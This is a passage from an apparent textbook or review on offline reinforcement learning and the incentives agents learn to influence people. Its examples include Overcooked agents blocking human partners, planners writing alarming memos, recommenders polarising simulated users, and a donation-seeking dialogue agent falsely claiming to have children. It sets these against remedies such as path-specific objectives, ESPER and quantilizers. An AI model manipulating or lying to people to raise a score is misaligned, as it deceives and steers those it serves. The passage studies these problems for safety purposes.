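In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues tried to change the partner's strategy for the rest of the game, rather than a single action, as leaving a plate does. Soups made only of tomatoes again counted double, this time in two kitchens where players could get in each other's way. The researchers recorded 20 new games in each kitchen. One player in each pair knew about the bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed players to try to influence their partners, so this dataset, unlike the first, contained such attempts.

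The agent needed some idea of what its partner was trying to do. The researchers trained a network $f$ to turn the last four situations, $h$, into eight numbers, $z$, that summarise the partner's current strategy. A second network, $d$, used $z$ to predict the partner's action $\tilde a$. In simplified form, the two networks were trained together to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(\tilde a \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right)$$

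The first term favours summaries that predict what the partner does. The second penalises sudden changes, because $p_0$ is the estimate from the previous step. The agent then learned its values with $z$ as an extra input, so the same move could have a different value depending on what the partner seemed to be doing.

In one game, the agent stood between its partner and the onions while the partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. With human partners, this method scored far higher than imitation or ordinary offline learning. It also beat an agent that received the same history but didn't have to summarise the partner's strategy.

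As a control, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All the agents then scored about the same, so the new method's advantage did not come from its agent doing its own share of the cooking better. But the control does not separate influencing a partner from adapting to one. The scripted partner never changes its behavior, so an agent that was only good at adapting to people would lose its advantage too. The blocking shows that some influence took place, but it is unclear how much of the extra score came from influence.

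The researchers wanted the agents to influence people, so they chose tasks that an agent could not do well without changing its partner's behaviour. The delivery bonus directly rewarded something the partner did. The tomato bonus is closer to the safety concern, because it was not defined in terms of the partner's behaviour, and the agent blocked the onions only to raise its score. The study shows that an offline learner can find ways of steering people when the records indicate that steering raises the score. It does not show how often this would happen in tasks that nobody designed for the purpose.

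### A planner that writes alarming memos

Suppose a company's planner writes memos on how a team should run each project, and the team decides whether to follow them. If the team ignores a memo, the project fails. In the records, the team carried out plain memos 50% of the time, and 80% of those projects succeeded. It carried out alarming memos, full of warnings about what would happen otherwise, 90% of the time, but people rushed and only 60% of those projects succeeded.

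Plain memos therefore led to success 40% of the time ($0.5 \times 0.8$), and alarming ones 54% ($0.9 \times 0.6$). A learner that maximises recorded success will write alarming memos, even though they make the work worse. It can learn this without feedback from its own plans, like the depot planner with its false deadlines.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) precisely defines this incentive. It represents a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant variables, and arrows for causal influence. For the memos, one path runs from the memo to whether the team carries it out, and from there to success. A second arrow runs directly from the memo to success, because the plan's content also affects success.

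An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it could get a different utility by choosing $X$ separately from its decision. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there must be some decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \text{observations}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \text{observations}\right]$$

$U_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if $X$ behaved as though the decision had been $d$, while everything else followed from the real decision. The best policy is to write alarming memos, which yields 0.54. If the memo stayed alarming but the team responded as it does to a plain memo, the success rate would be $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$. Because the two figures differ, the planner has a control incentive on the team's compliance. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that this kind of incentive and an agent's intention to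 cause an outcome have the same graphical criteria.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram allows such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Whether the incentive is present depends on the diagram's probabilities and utilities. The incentive would disappear if the team treated both kinds of memo alike.

This definition concerns the best policy for a given objective, regardless of where the agent's data came from. In the world, the agent's plans can affect outcomes through the team's compliance. The better an offline reinforcement learner estimates and optimises how its plans would do there, the closer it comes to the policy of an agent with the incentive. A plain imitator's objective does not include this effect.

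### Scoring success given execution

One remedy is to score memos only on the projects where the team carried them out. Another is a path-specific objective, which *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops for variables that an agent should not use as a means to an end. This objective scores each action as if those variables had the values they would take under a default action. With the plain memo as the default, the scores are as follows.

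| Scoring rule | Plain memo | Alarming memo | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success | 0.40 | 0.54 | Alarming |
| Success given execution | 0.80 | 0.60 | Plain |
| Success with compliance held at the plain memo's level | 0.40 | 0.30 | Plain |

Both remedies remove the reward for getting more memos carried out. Scoring plans by how often they succeed when carried out is simpler, but it can misjudge them because the team chooses which memos to follow. Suppose half of all projects are easy and half are hard, and plain and alarming memos contain identical plans. Out of 100 plain memos, the team carries out only the 50 for easy projects, and 40 succeed. Out of 100 alarming memos, it carries out all 50 for easy projects, of which 40 succeed, and 40 for hard projects, of which 14 succeed.

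These numbers reproduce the original records exactly, with success rates of 80% and 60% among the memos carried out. But the alarming memos only persuaded the team to attempt harder projects, and did not make anyone's work worse. A path-specific objective would count the 50 projects that the team would have carried out anyway and give both memos a score of 0.40. Calculating that score requires identifying those projects, which the records do not allow. Farquhar and colleagues note that, for effects that extend beyond one time step, even experiments generally cannot identify the quantities their method needs, so developers have to rely on assumptions or a causal model.

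Ignoring compliance also has a practical drawback. Under the simpler rule, a memo that the team follows only once in a hundred times gets a perfect score if it works whenever they follow it. A clearly written memo gets no credit for being easier to follow, although nobody would object to that kind of influence.

The simpler rule, which scores a plan's success given that people carry it out, also accounts only for *whether* they carry it out, but plans often influence *how* they do it. The drivers at the parcel depot carried out every plan, honest or not, so the rule would change nothing there and the planner would go on writing false deadlines. A path-specific objective could instead hold fixed how much the drivers hurry, but someone would have to measure that.

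Even where the method works, it removes only the agent's incentive to manipulate the protected variable. The agent may still affect that variable as a side effect of pursuing something else, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method for variables that are easy to manipulate deliberately but hard to damage by accident.

### Recommender systems that change their users

Much of the work on control incentives concerns recommender systems, which may change what users believe or like. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define user tampering as a recommender manipulating its users' opinions to get more engagement later. They call tampering learnable if changing users' preferences would raise the expected reward. They say a recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the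 same learning process would have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change preferences.

The second definition works well for planners trained on records. Training produced the same depot planner whether or not drivers obeyed deadlines after the file closed. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison is with a world where the influence never worked, even while the records were being made. If the tone of a memo had never affected compliance, the team would have carried out alarming memos as often as plain ones, 50% of the time. The recorded success rate would then be 0.30 for alarming memos and 0.40 for plain ones, so the learner would write plain memos. By this test, the memo planner exploits its influence on the team.

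In the simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, so they then clicked more on articles from their own side. The recommender first inferred which side a user was on, then showed them mostly opposing articles, and in the second half of the session showed them the articles they now liked more. It did not do this to centrists, whose preferences it could not usefully change. A much cruder strategy that did not deliberately polarise anyone earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs still produced the polarising one.

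This recommender learned by interacting with its five simulated users, so it had the feedback that training on records removes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) come much closer to offline training in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They generated 10,000 short histories of simulated users interacting with older recommenders, and used 7,500 of them to train a model of how users choose and how their preferences change. They then trained a new recommender by reinforcement learning against that model, without further interaction with the users.

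They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that satisfies people without changing their preferences much should do well on all three. The scores below come from testing each recommender on the original simulated users.

| Training | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
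|---|---|---|---|
| Direct interaction with the users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| User model learned from records | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| User model learned from records, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

Training from records did not make the recommender less manipulative. It got somewhat less engagement than the one that interacted with users, and did slightly worse by the other two standards. But the same records let the researchers predict the shifts and penalise them while keeping most of the engagement.

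The learned user model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score. Judged by the preferences users would have under random recommendations, the true score was −1.83, but the model's estimate was +1.48. The model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a developer who looked only at this estimate would have thought the unpenalised one fairly harmless.

Neither study involved real users, and both pairs of results depend on the researchers' rules for how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their simulated users behaved more predictably with some preferences than with others, which gave the recommender an incentive to push users toward the more predictable preferences.

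### From kitchens to conversations

Hong and colleagues suggested testing their finding next in dialogue, and members of the same group later trained agents to ask for donations to the charity Save the Children. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) started with 1,017 recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate up to $2. Few of the persuaders were very good at it, so the researchers used a language model to suggest better things to say in each finished conversation, a second model to write how the conversation might have continued, and a language model to estimate the donation. They then trained an agent by offline reinforcement learning on the resulting dataset, which was five times as large as the original.

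Fifteen people then talked to the agents. The new agent raised an average of $0.57, compared with $0.31 for one that imitated the most successful recorded conversations and $0.52 for one trained offline on invented conversations. The standard deviation was $0.75, so the five-cent lead over the offline-trained agent is very weak evidence that the new agent is better. The gaps were much wider with simulated donors, where the new agent raised $0.85, the imitating agent $0.42 and the offline-trained agent $0.64.

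In one sample conversation, the agent told a reluctant donor, "I have children of my own". A human persuader could have said this truthfully, but the agent could not. An agent that learns from what worked for people can learn to make such claims even though they are false when it makes them, and a reward based on donations does not penalise the lie.

In *Planning without Search* (2025), Hong, Dragan and Levine trained a small value function and left the language model itself untrained. The value function learned from 2,500 conversations between a simulated persuader and simulated sceptical donors to estimate how likely a persuasion strategy is to lead to a particular outcome. GPT-4 proposed a strategy, received the estimated chances of some good and bad outcomes, and could revise its proposal. The recorded donations averaged $0.21, and the new agent raised $0.87. Much of that increase came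 from using a stronger model, since GPT-4 raised $0.54 without the value function. The remaining $0.33 came from giving GPT-4 the value function's estimates and letting it revise its strategy. As with a planner built on LawZero's Predictor, the system that chooses what to say need not have been trained to influence anyone.

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) used persuasion for a purpose few people would object to, getting residents to flee a wildfire. It trained a system on recorded conversations in which an operator urges residents to leave. At each turn, the system picks one of several persuasion styles, and a language model writes the reply. People playing the residents agreed to leave 79% of the time, averaged over the characters, compared with 74% for a language model with no training data and 68% for one that looked up similar past conversations. The raw counts were closer, with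 44 successes in 54 conversations for the trained system and 42 in 54 for the model with no training data.

In Zhang and colleagues' first test, which used simulated residents, the trained system had come last, with 63% against 81% and 78%. Simulations can evidently rank the methods wrongly, so the recommender results also call for caution. Zhang and colleagues then revised the simulated residents using what they had learned from the human conversations, and the trained system came first with 92%. Because they had already seen the human results, the new simulation adds little independent support.

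## The Decision Transformer: why asking for a high return can reproduce luck

The *Overcooked* agent learned to steer people by comparing the estimated values of different actions. By contrast, a return-conditioned model asked for a high return imitates what people did in episodes that earned one. But some of those episodes ended well through luck, and repeating their actions won't reliably earn the same return.

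### From a recorded week to a plan

The Decision Transformer is a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that trains on recorded episodes instead of text. Each step of an episode becomes three items in a sequence: the return-to-go, the situation and the action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The parcel depot's recorded week, with 90, 85, 95, 80 and 100 on-time parcels, has returns-to-go of 450, 360, 275, 180 and 100. The network therefore reads the week as

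$$(450, s_1, a_1,\; 360, s_2, a_2,\; 275, s_3, a_3,\; 180, s_4, a_4,\; 100, s_5, a_5)$$

At each situation the network predicts the recorded action from the items before it, looking back over a fixed number of steps. When the actions come from a list, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \hat R_{\le t},\, s_{\le t},\, a_{<t})$$

For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, it minimises the squared error instead. Bad weeks count as much as good ones, because they show what dispatchers do in weeks that end badly.

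To use the model, someone enters a target return, say 480 for the week, along with Monday's situation. The model outputs Monday's plan. If the depot delivers 90 parcels on time, ordinary code subtracts them from the target, and the model plans Tuesday with a target of 390. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a low target can make the model imitate mediocre episodes, and a very high one can take it outside the data. Bad luck partway through the week can also take it outside the data. If the depot delivers only 60 parcels on time on Monday, the target for the other four days is 420, or 105 a day, which is more than the best day in the recorded week.

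*Decision Transformer* illustrates the method with routes through a network of points, where each step subtracts one from the return until the traveller reaches the goal. The model trained only on random walks, but it produced shortest paths when asked for the highest possible return. On nine sets of records from simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning and 46.4 for plain imitation.

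A simpler method, imitating only the best tenth of the episodes, did about as well as the Decision Transformer when there was plenty of data. It scored 56.7 on a set of eight simulated-robot datasets, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. With much less data, learning from all the episodes helped a great deal. In the video game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and the simpler method scored 28.5. Asking for a high return is roughly a way of imitating the best episodes while still learning from the others. This works when the best episodes resulted from the player's actions rather than luck, and most of these benchmarks involve little or no chance.

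### A gamble that resembles a sure thing

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a small example where the Decision Transformer fails. A player chooses once among three actions, and the records contain each action equally often. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The other gamble is worse on average and never pays exactly 1.

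Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned model learns the recorded policy $\pi_\beta$, reweighted by how often each action led to the requested return $g$. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write this as

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

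For the gamble that can pay 1, this gives

$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \frac13$$

The model gambles a third of the time and plays safe the other two thirds, so its average return is

$$\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17$$

It loses on average, although the records contain an action that always pays exactly what the user asked for.

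More data does not help, because training teaches the model what fraction of the episodes that ended with 1 were gambles, and the correct fraction is one third. A larger dataset only makes the estimate more precise. The dataset also contains the losing gambles, but the model learns them as examples of how to get a large loss, so they don't affect what it does when asked for 1.

The request did raise the chance of getting 1, from 1/2 in the records to 5/6. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this always happens in one sense: exact imitation of the successful episodes cannot lower the success rate. The proof also gives the size of the improvement. At each decision, let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of success after action $a$ under the recorded policy. The relative gain from changing that one decision equals

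$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2$$

where $a$ varies as it did in the records. In the gambling example the three success rates are 0, 1/2 and 1, so the formula gives 2/3, which is the relative increase from 1/2 to 5/6. When actions differ little, the gain almost vanishes. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, only a hundredth of the available improvement.

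This guarantee covers the chance of hitting the target, which may not be what the developers care about. Russo warns that counting every return above a threshold as a success can favour the wrong behaviour. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the records contain two actions equally often. One always returns 0.9, and the other returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A model asked for 1 will always choose the second action, and the average return falls from 0.5 in the records to 0.1.

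Asking for 0.9 would solve that problem, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good action yields a return of 1 with probability 90% but appears in only 10% of the records, while a bad action yields 1 with probability 10% and appears in the rest. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all episodes, so a model asked for 1 chooses each action half the time and succeeds half the time. Asking for 0, the only other recorded return, would not help. A method that compares average returns would choose the good action and succeed 90% of the time.

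### Which requests a model can reliably meet

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when a request is safe from this problem. Let $I(\tau)$ be any summary of an episode $\tau$, such as its return or final situation, and let $z$ be the requested value. The request is consistently achievable if a model asked for $z$ always produces an episode with $I(\tau) = z$. For a model with unlimited data and a full view of the episode so far, this holds for a value found in the records if and only if, at every step,

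$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, I(\tau) = z)$$

In words, knowing that an episode ended in $z$ must not help predict how the world will respond to the next action. The gamble violates this condition because it wins half the time overall, but it won every time in the episodes that ended with 1.

The reason is that a recorded episode combines the player's choices with the world's responses, and the model can reproduce only the choices. If the responses in episodes that reached $z$ were no different from usual, copying the choices reproduces those episodes. (An earlier version of the theorem looked only at the latest situation and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version requires the whole history.)

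The remedy is to ask for something that does not depend on luck. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, trains a model to respond to an *expected* return, in three stages. First, a neural network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters $I$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p_\phi(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I)\right]$$

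The first term favours clusters that help predict the player's actions. The second penalises clusters that help a rival network $p_\phi$, which is continually trained to predict as well as possible, predict how the world responds. The two weights $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. In the second stage, ESPER calculates the average return of each cluster. In the third, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned model on these averages instead of the episodes' actual returns.

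In the gambling example, the clusters should correspond to the three actions. Winning and losing gambles then get the same label, −2.5, and only the safe action gets the label 1. If nothing is random, every episode can have its own cluster, and ESPER reduces to the ordinary method.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on this gamble and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column when it should. Half the records came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always played in that column to exploit this mistake. The other game was a short version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile. The scores are each method's best average, and the maximum on every task is 1.

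| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The gambling result is close to the calculated −0.17, given a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million recorded steps than on 5% of them. In Connect Four, replacing the transformer with a simpler network cut the return-conditioned model's score from 0.80 to 0.24, while ESPER's stayed at 0.99.

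The 2048 result now looks less secure. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.93 for a standard Decision Transformer trained on the same kind of 2048 data, well above ESPER's 0.81. This version always takes the action with the highest predicted probability. In the gambling example, that rule would choose the safe action every time, since its probability is two thirds. The two implementations may differ in other ways, so this might not explain the whole gap.

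Taking the most likely action does not solve the general problem either. If 70% of the recorded actions had been the gamble and 30% the safe choice, winning gambles would make up 35% of all episodes and safe wins 30%. The gamble would then be the most likely action, and the model would choose it every time.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and training two networks against each other can be unstable. The resulting clusters also vary from run to run, which affects final performance.

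### When return conditioning is nearly optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for the ordinary method under three conditions:

- At least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes, from every starting situation, earned exactly the requested return.
- Each action has one usual result, and the world departs from it with probability at most $\epsilon$.
- The target falls by the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

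With rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of $H$ steps, the return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If nothing is random after the start, $\epsilon$ is zero, and a model asked for the best achievable return will achieve it. But a little randomness can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the world departs from the usual result 1% of the time, 5% of episodes earned the requested return, and an episode lasts ten steps. The bound on the shortfall is then $0.01 \times 22 \times 100 = 22$, although no episode can earn more than 10. This is a worst case, and a real model may do much better, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in some problems the true shortfall is as large as the bound, up to a constant factor.

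The method can also need an enormous amount of data even when nothing in the task is random. In one constructed task with $H$ steps, the model prefers the better first action only when asked for a return above $H/2$, and the recorded player earns any such return with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. For a 20-step task, that is at most one episode in ten billion. A method that learns values step by step needs only examples of the individual steps.

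For the same reason, return-conditioned models generally can't combine parts of different episodes, even with unlimited data. In the *Overcooked* plate example, a return-conditioned model asked for a delivery by the partner would have no example in which putting the plate down led to success, so nothing in its training data would favor doing so. This makes it less likely to find new ways of influencing people, but also less likely to find better plans of any kind.

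Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that value-based methods did much better than the Decision Transformer in simulated mazes where good routes had to combine parts of different recordings. But the Decision Transformer did better when trained on only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand handling a pen.

### Asking for a great day at the depot

In planning, much of the luck comes during execution. Suppose the depot's dispatchers wrote a tight schedule, with no slack, on 20% of days. On 30% of those days, traffic was light and every driver arrived on time, so the depot delivered 100 parcels on time. Otherwise the schedule failed and the depot delivered 50. On the other 80% of days, the dispatchers wrote ordinary schedules, and the depot delivered 100 parcels 10% of the time and 85 the rest.

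A return-conditioned planner asked for 100 parcels writes a tight schedule with probability

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.43$$

Tight schedules average 65 parcels and ordinary ones 86.5, so the planner averages about 77, while the dispatchers it learned from averaged 82. Asking for a great day made the planner do worse than the dispatchers because a great day depends on light traffic and punctual drivers, which the planner can't control.

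The false deadlines discussed earlier look much the same in the records because they also went with very good days. But those plans made the drivers hurry, so the good execution would happen again if the plan were repeated. A return-conditioned planner treats both cases the same way, writing more of whatever preceded good days, whether or not the plan caused the good execution.

ESPER would separate the two. If its clusters matched the types of plan, it would label tight schedules with their poor average and stop writing them when asked for the best result. But it would also label false deadlines with their high average, so an ideal version of ESPER would write them every morning. The ordinary return-conditioned planner wrote them on about 31% of mornings. Correcting for luck gives the planner a better estimate of what its plans cause, including their influence on people.

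### When a model takes its own choice for an expert's

Return-conditioned models have a second problem, which also affects plain imitation. A sequence model treats the actions it has generated as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion.

In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. Each record shows which box the expert opened and that it contained the prize, but not what the expert had been told.

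A model trained on these records will pick a box at random, since the expert opened each one half the time. If it picks box 1, it will predict a prize with certainty, because box 1 always held the prize when the expert chose it. The real chance is one half, because the model's random choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about where the prize is.

The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, using the $\mathrm{do}$ notation from LawZero's framework. If $\theta$ is the location of the prize and $a$ the chosen box, then

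$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac12$$

The model can learn from what it finds in the box but not from having chosen it.

With repeated choices, the error can compound. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert usually plays the best machine. The model then becomes more likely to play machine 3 again, and it treats each repetition as further evidence that the machine is the best.

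The model that made this error settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each. In one of them, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. The model that treated its choices as interventions was playing mainly the best machine by the end of all three runs.

Suppose dispatchers at the depot wrote tight schedules when a phone call had told them the week would be quiet, and nobody recorded the calls. If a planner happens to write a tight schedule on Monday, that schedule is part of its input on Tuesday. In the records, tight Monday schedules came in quiet weeks, so the planner becomes more likely to write another. Monday's results may correct this, but only if they clearly show how busy the week is.

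Asking for a high return can cause the same error before the planner acts. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an intervention. In the records, a great week was evidence that the dispatcher had heard good news. A high target typed in by a user is not, but the model responds as if it were.

Adding more recorded episodes would not fix this, even if the file contained every possible sequence, because the records leave out the expert's reasons. Ortega and colleagues propose having the model make its own choices during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done instead. That requires new interaction, so it can't be done with a fixed file. Using records alone, developers would have to make assumptions about what the experts knew. The problem is small when the model's other inputs reveal the same facts, so the depot could reduce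 it a lot by recording the phone calls. Retraining on the model's own output makes the problem worse, because the model's unfounded choices are added to the file and look like those of an informed expert.

### Changing the return signal

Several papers from 2026 report a more basic problem, that return-conditioned models often respond only weakly to the requested return. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, gave models a range of target returns in simulated robot tasks and measured the typical gap between the requested and achieved scores. The gap was 21.39 points for the Decision Transformer, and in one of the three robot environments the models behaved almost the same whatever the target.

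Q-ALIGN DT, a version of the Decision Transformer, learns a value function alongside the model. Training penalises the model whenever asking for a higher return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This cut the average gap to 9.01 points, and the total score over nine datasets with high targets rose from 685.4 to 856.9. The tests covered only standard simulated robot tasks, so they provide little evidence about the gambling problem.

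*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) replaces the return with the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the usual choice in that situation. This deals with luck if the estimates are good, because $Q$ averages over a gamble's possible outcomes, so the gamble gets the same label whether it wins or loses. But just adding the advantage as an input did not work well. Changing the requested advantage altered the model's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise it starts from.

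Even a responsive model has a limitation here, because a request for a certain advantage discourages actions that are *better* than requested. Zhou and Levine's method therefore compares the model's outputs for a high and a low advantage, and moves the action in the direction of the difference. In theory, this gives a policy of the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \hat\pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

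where $\hat\pi$ imitates the records and a smaller $\beta$ favours high-advantage actions more strongly. With some further changes to training, the method outperformed earlier reinforcement learning methods on 26 long tasks with sparse rewards.

Two methods change how the network receives the return, but neither removes luck from it. The decoupled version that Wang and colleagues tested on 2048 uses only the latest return-to-go, because the earlier ones add only the rewards already received. It improved on the Decision Transformer by about 10% on simulated robots but scored the same 0.93 on 2048. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, feeds the return into the network's representation of the situation, which shortens the sequence by a third.

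The two methods that add a value function also make the model less of an imitator. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealised conditions, Q-ALIGN DT chooses the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. As $\beta$ shrinks, Zhou and Levine's policy approaches the same choice, but only among actions found in the records. Offline reinforcement learners also choose the action with the highest estimated value. Both methods therefore weaken the main safety case for return-conditioned agents, in which the researcher Sam Marks argues that they imitate high-scoring human behaviour instead of maximising a score.

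## Sam Marks's proposal: imitating high-scoring human behaviour instead of maximising a score

Marks made this safety case in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* (2022) by comparing two ways to get a computer to draw a cat. The first adjusts a picture until an image classifier's score for "cat" is as high as possible, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. The second trains a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, on captioned pictures and then requests one captioned "cat", which produces a normal-looking cat. Marks expects an agent that maximises a score to distort the world as the first method distorts the picture. An agent that models what people do, and then produces the kind of behaviour that scores well, should leave the world looking normal.

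### What imitation adds to offline training

Part of the case for Marks's proposal applies to any method that learns from records. The agent doesn't explore during training, so it never causes damage, such as knocking over a vase, by trying actions to see what happens.

The rest of the argument depends on imitation. People show restraint that nobody wrote into the score. If nobody in the records knocks over vases, a model of those records is unlikely to do so, even if breaking one doesn't lower the score and the fastest route goes through one. Because imitators rarely find new strategies, good or bad, the agent is also less likely to discover ways of cheating the score, deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Marks describes these points as sketches of arguments that are worth testing experimentally.

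An agent that imitates high-scoring people can do little better than the best people in its records. To improve it further, Marks suggests continuing to train the model on its own recorded attempts, as the online Decision Transformer does. Fine-tuning it to maximise the score would also improve it, but Marks thinks this would probably ruin the safety advantages.

### The alarming memos again

Suppose the records in the memo example contain equal numbers of plain memos, which led to success 40% of the time, and alarming ones, which did so 54% of the time. A learner that maximises success writes only alarming memos, but a return-conditioned model asked for success writes them as often as they appear among the recorded successes:

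$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.54}{0.5 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.54}{0.94} \approx 57\%$$

The people in the records wrote alarming memos 50% of the time, so asking for success adds only about seven percentage points. But both methods favour alarming memos, and how much they differ depends on how often each kind of memo succeeded. If plain memos had succeeded only 1% of the time, the return-conditioned model would write alarming ones 98% of the time.

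### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks distinguishes three kinds of request. The simplest is a fixed target that would satisfy the user, such as 100 points. If the target stays the same while the agent improves, the agent resembles a satisficer, which looks for a good enough result rather than the best one.

Marks prefers to ask for a top percentile of the scores so far, and compares this to a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer takes a distribution of actions that people trust, sorts the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent. If $D(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$ and $q$ is the fraction kept, then, ignoring ties at the boundary,

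$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. So if no action has negative harm, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. With the top 10% ($q = 0.1$), a disaster that people cause once in 10,000 attempts happens at most once in 1,000. These limits hold however badly the utility is specified.

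The limit weakens if the quantilizer chooses separately at each step. Suppose the parcel depot's dispatchers write the plan with the highest expected utility on 10% of mornings. A planner that picks from the top 10% each morning will write that plan every day, whereas dispatchers choosing independently each morning would write it five mornings in a row only once in 100,000 weeks. A quantilizer that ranks whole weeks keeps the tenfold limit, but it needs records of enough weeks.

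Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by *expected* utility, while Marks's version selects episodes by the score they actually got. With $q = 0.5$, Taylor's quantilizer would rank every alarming memo above every plain one and write only alarming memos. In Marks's version, the successes are the top 47% of recorded projects, and asking the planner for a success produces an alarming memo 57% of the time. Ranking by expected utility avoids rewarding luck but, as with ESPER, makes the planner exploit its influence more fully.

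Marks's third option is exponential weighting, which makes each plan more likely in proportion to the exponential of its score. Marks is more nervous about this one because a high enough score can make a plan likely however rare it is. If one recorded plan in a million scores 20 points more than all the others, and each point multiplies a plan's weight by $e$, the agent will choose that plan 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer using the top 10% would choose it at most once in 100,000 attempts.

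### When imitation is reward maximisation with a penalty

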